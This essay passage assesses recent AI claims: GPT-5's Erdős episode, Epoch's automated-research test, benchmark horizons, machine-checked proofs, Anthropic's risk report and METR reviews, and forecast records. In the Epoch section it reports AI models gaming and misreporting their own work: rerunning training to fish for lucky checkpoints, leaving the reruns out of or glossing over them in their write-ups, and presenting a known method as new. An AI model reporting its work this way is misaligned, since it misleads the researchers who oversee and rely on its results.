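2. Do the paper and the headline agree? IBM's press release had "near real-time" where its measurements gave a slowdown factor of 83 or more per hertz.
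3. Which control did the team run? Eon's film had no rewired control to show whether the fly's wiring mattered.
4. Who outside the team could inspect the work? Eon published code for its old brain model but not for the new link to the body.
5. If the claim is a forecast, did it have a date and a test? Markram's TED promise had a date, but he never specified what would count as a digital brain.

Judged by these checks, some recent AI claims were overstated and others have held up completely. In one important case, a company said too little.

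### Ten problems "listed as open"

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hard problems, and Thomas Bloom's website tracks which ones remain open. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5, OpenAI's language model, had identified solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes how the claim grew between the two posts.

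A problem can be "listed as open" without being "previously unsolved". *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports Bloom's reply that a problem is "open" on his site if he personally knows of no paper that solves it. GPT-5 had found such papers. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, called it embarrassing. Weil deleted the post and said he had misunderstood Sellke's post, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend only to be smacked down*.

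The first two checks would have caught the mistake, and the fourth explains why it lasted only a few days. Bloom's list and the papers are public, so he could show that Weil was wrong without any information from OpenAI, whereas Eon's critics needed information from the company to do the same.

Bloom also thought the model's literature search was "already useful and impressive enough" without the exaggeration. That seems right, since GPT-5 had found ten solutions that the person who maintains the list had missed.

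### A discovery that two models failed to make

A year later, the exaggeration came from the models' own reports. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tested whether a model could carry out AI research from the first idea to the final result. Epoch gave 3,000 hours of processor time each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, and asked them to invent a post-training technique, a way to improve a language model after its initial training on text. Epoch compared the results with SDPO, a recent human-invented technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had access to the internet.

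On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement over a strong baseline, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar running times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15 percent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The models' write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. If a useless method's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points. Liu found a similar bias in fly models when a modeller keeps only the settings at which the real wiring does well. Fable 5's working notes describe its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns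 only in passing, and Sol's left out its own. Both write-ups also explained their mechanisms at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

Epoch also tried the task on newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. This resembles the Erdős mistake, which Thomas Bloom noticed, because a known result again appeared as a new one. Here, nobody would have noticed if Epoch hadn't gone through the model's work.

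The failure is informative because Epoch had a human result to compare with, kept the first two models from seeing it, and corrected for speed and repeated runs. But this is a single task, and a hard one, because researchers mostly publish the attempts that worked. Owen and Bye also note that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. It is fair to conclude from their result that models cannot do this yet, but not that they are far from doing it.

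### What a benchmark score counts

The first check applies to ordinary benchmark scores as much as to neuron counts. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models, publishes a widely quoted measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Automating AI Research* (2026), from Import AI, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that the horizon rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. That is real progress, a more than thousandfold increase. But a headline such as "AI does 12-hour tasks" leaves out the 50 percent success rate, much as IBM's "1/83 of real time" left out the firing rate. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizon is several times shorter and reached three hours only in April 2026.

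Benchmarks also tend to use tasks that are easy to grade. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a newsletter post about two case studies, argues that tests of this kind miss much of what researchers do. To test models on more realistic work, Epoch gave them some of its own regular jobs, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two models scored 65 percent on average. The successors to those models lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that they also fell short of the standard for an employee.

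The same tests make it hard to dismiss benchmarks as meaningless, as critics did IBM's neuron counts. In an earlier trial, an Epoch researcher gave models tasks from his own job, and they failed all of them. He expected that to change by the end of the decade. Models later scored 65 percent, though the tasks were not identical.

### Why a stranger can check a proof

In late 2026, AI laboratories announced several mathematical results with machine-checked proofs, which pass the fourth check better than any of the brain simulation announcements. On 24 November, OpenAI proved how many operations the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, requires in a standard model of computation (Andreas Maier, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, 2026). On 2 December, Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces (Matemáticas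 y sus fronteras, *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, 2026). On 4 December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, 2026).

In a proof-checking language such as Lean, the author writes out every definition and every step in a formal notation. A small program called the kernel then compares each step with a fixed set of rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks one. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even might run like this:

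- a = 2m and b = 2n, by the definition of "even"
- a + b = 2m + 2n, by substitution
- 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), by the distributive law
- a + b is therefore twice a whole number, so it is even

A proof checker's kernel tests whether each line of a formal proof follows from the rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, or on whether a model found it through insight or many lucky guesses. A longer proof takes more time to check, but the kernel checks it in the same way.

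A claim to have copied a brain can't be checked in this way, because it concerns both a physical object and the program's inner workings. Testing it requires measuring the brain, and the measurements are always incomplete. Nobody has recorded every neuron in a fly, let alone in every situation a fly might meet. Marder's crustacean circuits produce the same rhythm from different ion channels, and a worm's wiring can make a fly's body walk, so many mechanisms could produce the behaviour that a model matches. Each test a brain model passes makes it more believable, but no number of tests can prove the claim.

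Even a perfect proof leaves two questions for people to answer. One is whether the formal statement matches the famous problem in the headline, which is the first check again. The conjecture that OpenAI disproved concerns smooth four-dimensional spheres, and is not the Poincaré conjecture that Grigori Perelman proved in 2002–2003. The Fourier result likewise holds for a particular kind of circuit. An expert has to read the definitions to check this, but the definitions are usually far shorter than the proof.

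The other question is who found the argument first, which the kernel can't determine. The papers that GPT-5 found did solve the ten Erdős problems. A machine check of those solutions would have succeeded, but Weil's post would still have been wrong because the solutions weren't new. Novelty is easier to judge for a famous problem, because many specialists would have noticed an earlier solution. For a lesser-known problem on a long list, somebody has to search the literature.

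### A report that said too little

In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR had access to a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, focuses on the difference between the two versions. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just below two times. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the report's leading indicators.

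The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was defensible as arithmetic, since 1.97 is less than 2. It was misleading because 2 was the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, and readers would have assumed there was some distance left. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy sets the threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research. The company meets it if it observes or expects such progress and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its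 threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

Anthropic's public report fails the second check because it made the company's research sound slower than the private report did. IBM's press release failed the same check by making its simulation sound faster than the paper did. Anthropic's understatement was more consequential, and a reader who used the check only to catch boasting would have missed it.

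METR also published a broader study of Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Several other figures that circulated at the same time measure different things.

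| Speed-up | What it measures | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | Growth of Anthropic's capability index since October 2025, against its earlier growth | Other reasonable assumptions give 1.1 to 2.9 |
| 1.4 | The same comparison with other developers' models included | Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models less tuned to benchmarks |
| 1.8 | Human time saved on one task by using Fable 5 instead of the older Opus 4.6 | A pilot on a single task |
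| 12 | How much faster Anthropic staff felt they worked with the best internal model | Informal polls on Slack, with votes by emoji |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the lower figure of 1.4 and METR's two explanations for it.

The figures of 2 and 12 could both be roughly right. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, reasons that researchers' ideas are only one source of better models, with computing power as the other. For AI to double overall progress through better ideas alone, the rate of useful ideas would have to rise two- to threefold. Finding those ideas takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, and the computing available for experiments stays on its old path, then

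rate of ideas ∝ √(labour × experiments)

so researchers would have to work four to nine times faster. Good ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which leads Cotra to a guess of about ten. This fits the staff's estimate of 12 surprisingly well, as she notes, but METR regards the polls as very loose evidence, and her formula is deliberately simple.

For the third check, a comparison with Anthropic's own past is weak because much else changed in the same period. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but its judgment that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration is subjective. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes closer to a rewired control. Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned people to one of two models and asked them all to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model. People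 using Fable 5 did as well after about 4.4 hours of active work as the others did in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times. The design isolates the effect of the newer model, but the task had a clear score and no group worked unaided.

The result of the fourth check is mixed. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, took no payment, interviewed staff and saw scores for unreleased models, though it did not try those models itself. Few outsiders have examined a brain project so closely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers speed up. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

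Outside reviews that can be described as "independent" also differ a good deal in what the reviewers can see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the company's report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it removed nothing.

As usual, the press simplified METR's result. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) carried a summary that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". The summary left out that the result applied only to well-specified tasks and had a range of 1.3 to 3.

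Even so, the simplified headline was closer to METR's estimate than many experts' forecasts had been. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. One reason is that the acceleration is clear only when the data include models the company has not released. METR had warned of a similar oversight in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which criticised Anthropic for overlooking, in its previous risk report, the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

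### Who expected too much, and who too little

The fifth check requires forecasts with dates and measures, and AI has many more of these than brain simulation had. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. In the table, FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming test, and superforecasters are people with excellent records at predicting world events.

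| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
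| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize class | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026 |

Todd's first two forecasts were more optimistic than most people's but still greatly underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd thinks someone would have done well by taking what these leaders predicted for the next six months and expecting it to take six to 18 months.

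He isn't a neutral judge, because a finding that nearly everyone was too cautious favours his own argument, made in March 2025, that AI with general human-level abilities might well arrive by 2030. His measures are also weighted towards benchmarks and revenue. On employment and economic growth, he agrees that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects yet. But the misses on his list are too big for biased selection to explain them all. For example, the researchers' median date for a major mathematical result was off by almost three decades.

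*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, instead overestimated the pace of progress on most of its measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on its quantitative measures had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and they later raised this to about 75 percent. They could grade their own scenario because they had included many claims that could turn out false. The scenario underestimated revenue, however, putting the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

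*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tracker from AI Forecast Ledger, gives a less flattering count. By August 2026 it had settled five prominent predictions and marked four as missed. Three of the misses were company leaders' predictions for 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted that by then AI would be writing 90 percent of code, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would have joined the workforce.

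Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample. The ledger's method also treats a forecast that comes true a few months late the same as one that never comes true. Amodei's forecast probably came true late, at least inside his own company, where Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into production by August 2026. Unlike the ledger's method, Todd's gives credit for near misses, so the two can reach different conclusions about the same people and both be right.

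Todd could watch test scores and revenue climb towards or past these forecasts, but Markram's audience had no measure that would have shown a digital brain getting closer. Lateness alone doesn't separate the AI forecasts from Markram's. A six-month prediction that takes 18 months takes three times as long as promised, and at that rate a brain promised in 2009 for 2019 would arrive in 2039.

### Where the comparison with brains fails

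Brain modellers claim to have reproduced something that already exists, so the inside of the model matters, and a simulated fly that walks is poor evidence for the brain model behind it. AI laboratories mostly claim that a system can do a task, and behaviour can be direct evidence of that. For example, a model that repairs a program has shown that it can do so, whatever goes on inside it. The stricter standard also applies when a laboratory makes a claim about the inside of its model, such as what the model is aiming at, because two models with different aims can behave identically in a test.

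IBM enlarged its brain simulations for years without naming a task that the bigger ones did better, whereas in AI, more computing and data have gone together with better scores on tasks that people outside the companies set and grade. Anyone who had concluded from the cat-scale affair that greater size doesn't bring greater ability would have been badly unprepared for language models.

Hardly anybody depended on whether a simulated cortex worked, but businesses and individuals pay $100 billion a year for AI models and can stop paying if the models disappoint them. That spending is a crude but useful outside check. The products are unlikely to be mostly for show, though the spending doesn't prove that a model reasons well or is safe.

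The evidence a company withholds can weaken its claims or strengthen them. In the code Eon withheld, a critic would most likely have found that a controller, rather than the simulated brain, was producing the fly's behavior. Anthropic's unreleased models turned out to strengthen the case that progress had sped up, so outsiders who treated the missing evidence as a sign of weakness would have guessed wrong.

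General distrust of announcements therefore has a poor record in AI, though it would have served well for most promises about brains. After the Erdős episode, Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the company's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". Todd recalls that when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems and seemed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem too. Bloom was right to object to one false statement about ten problems, but Olson took that statement as a sign of where the technology was heading, and the mistake was a very poor guide to the following year.
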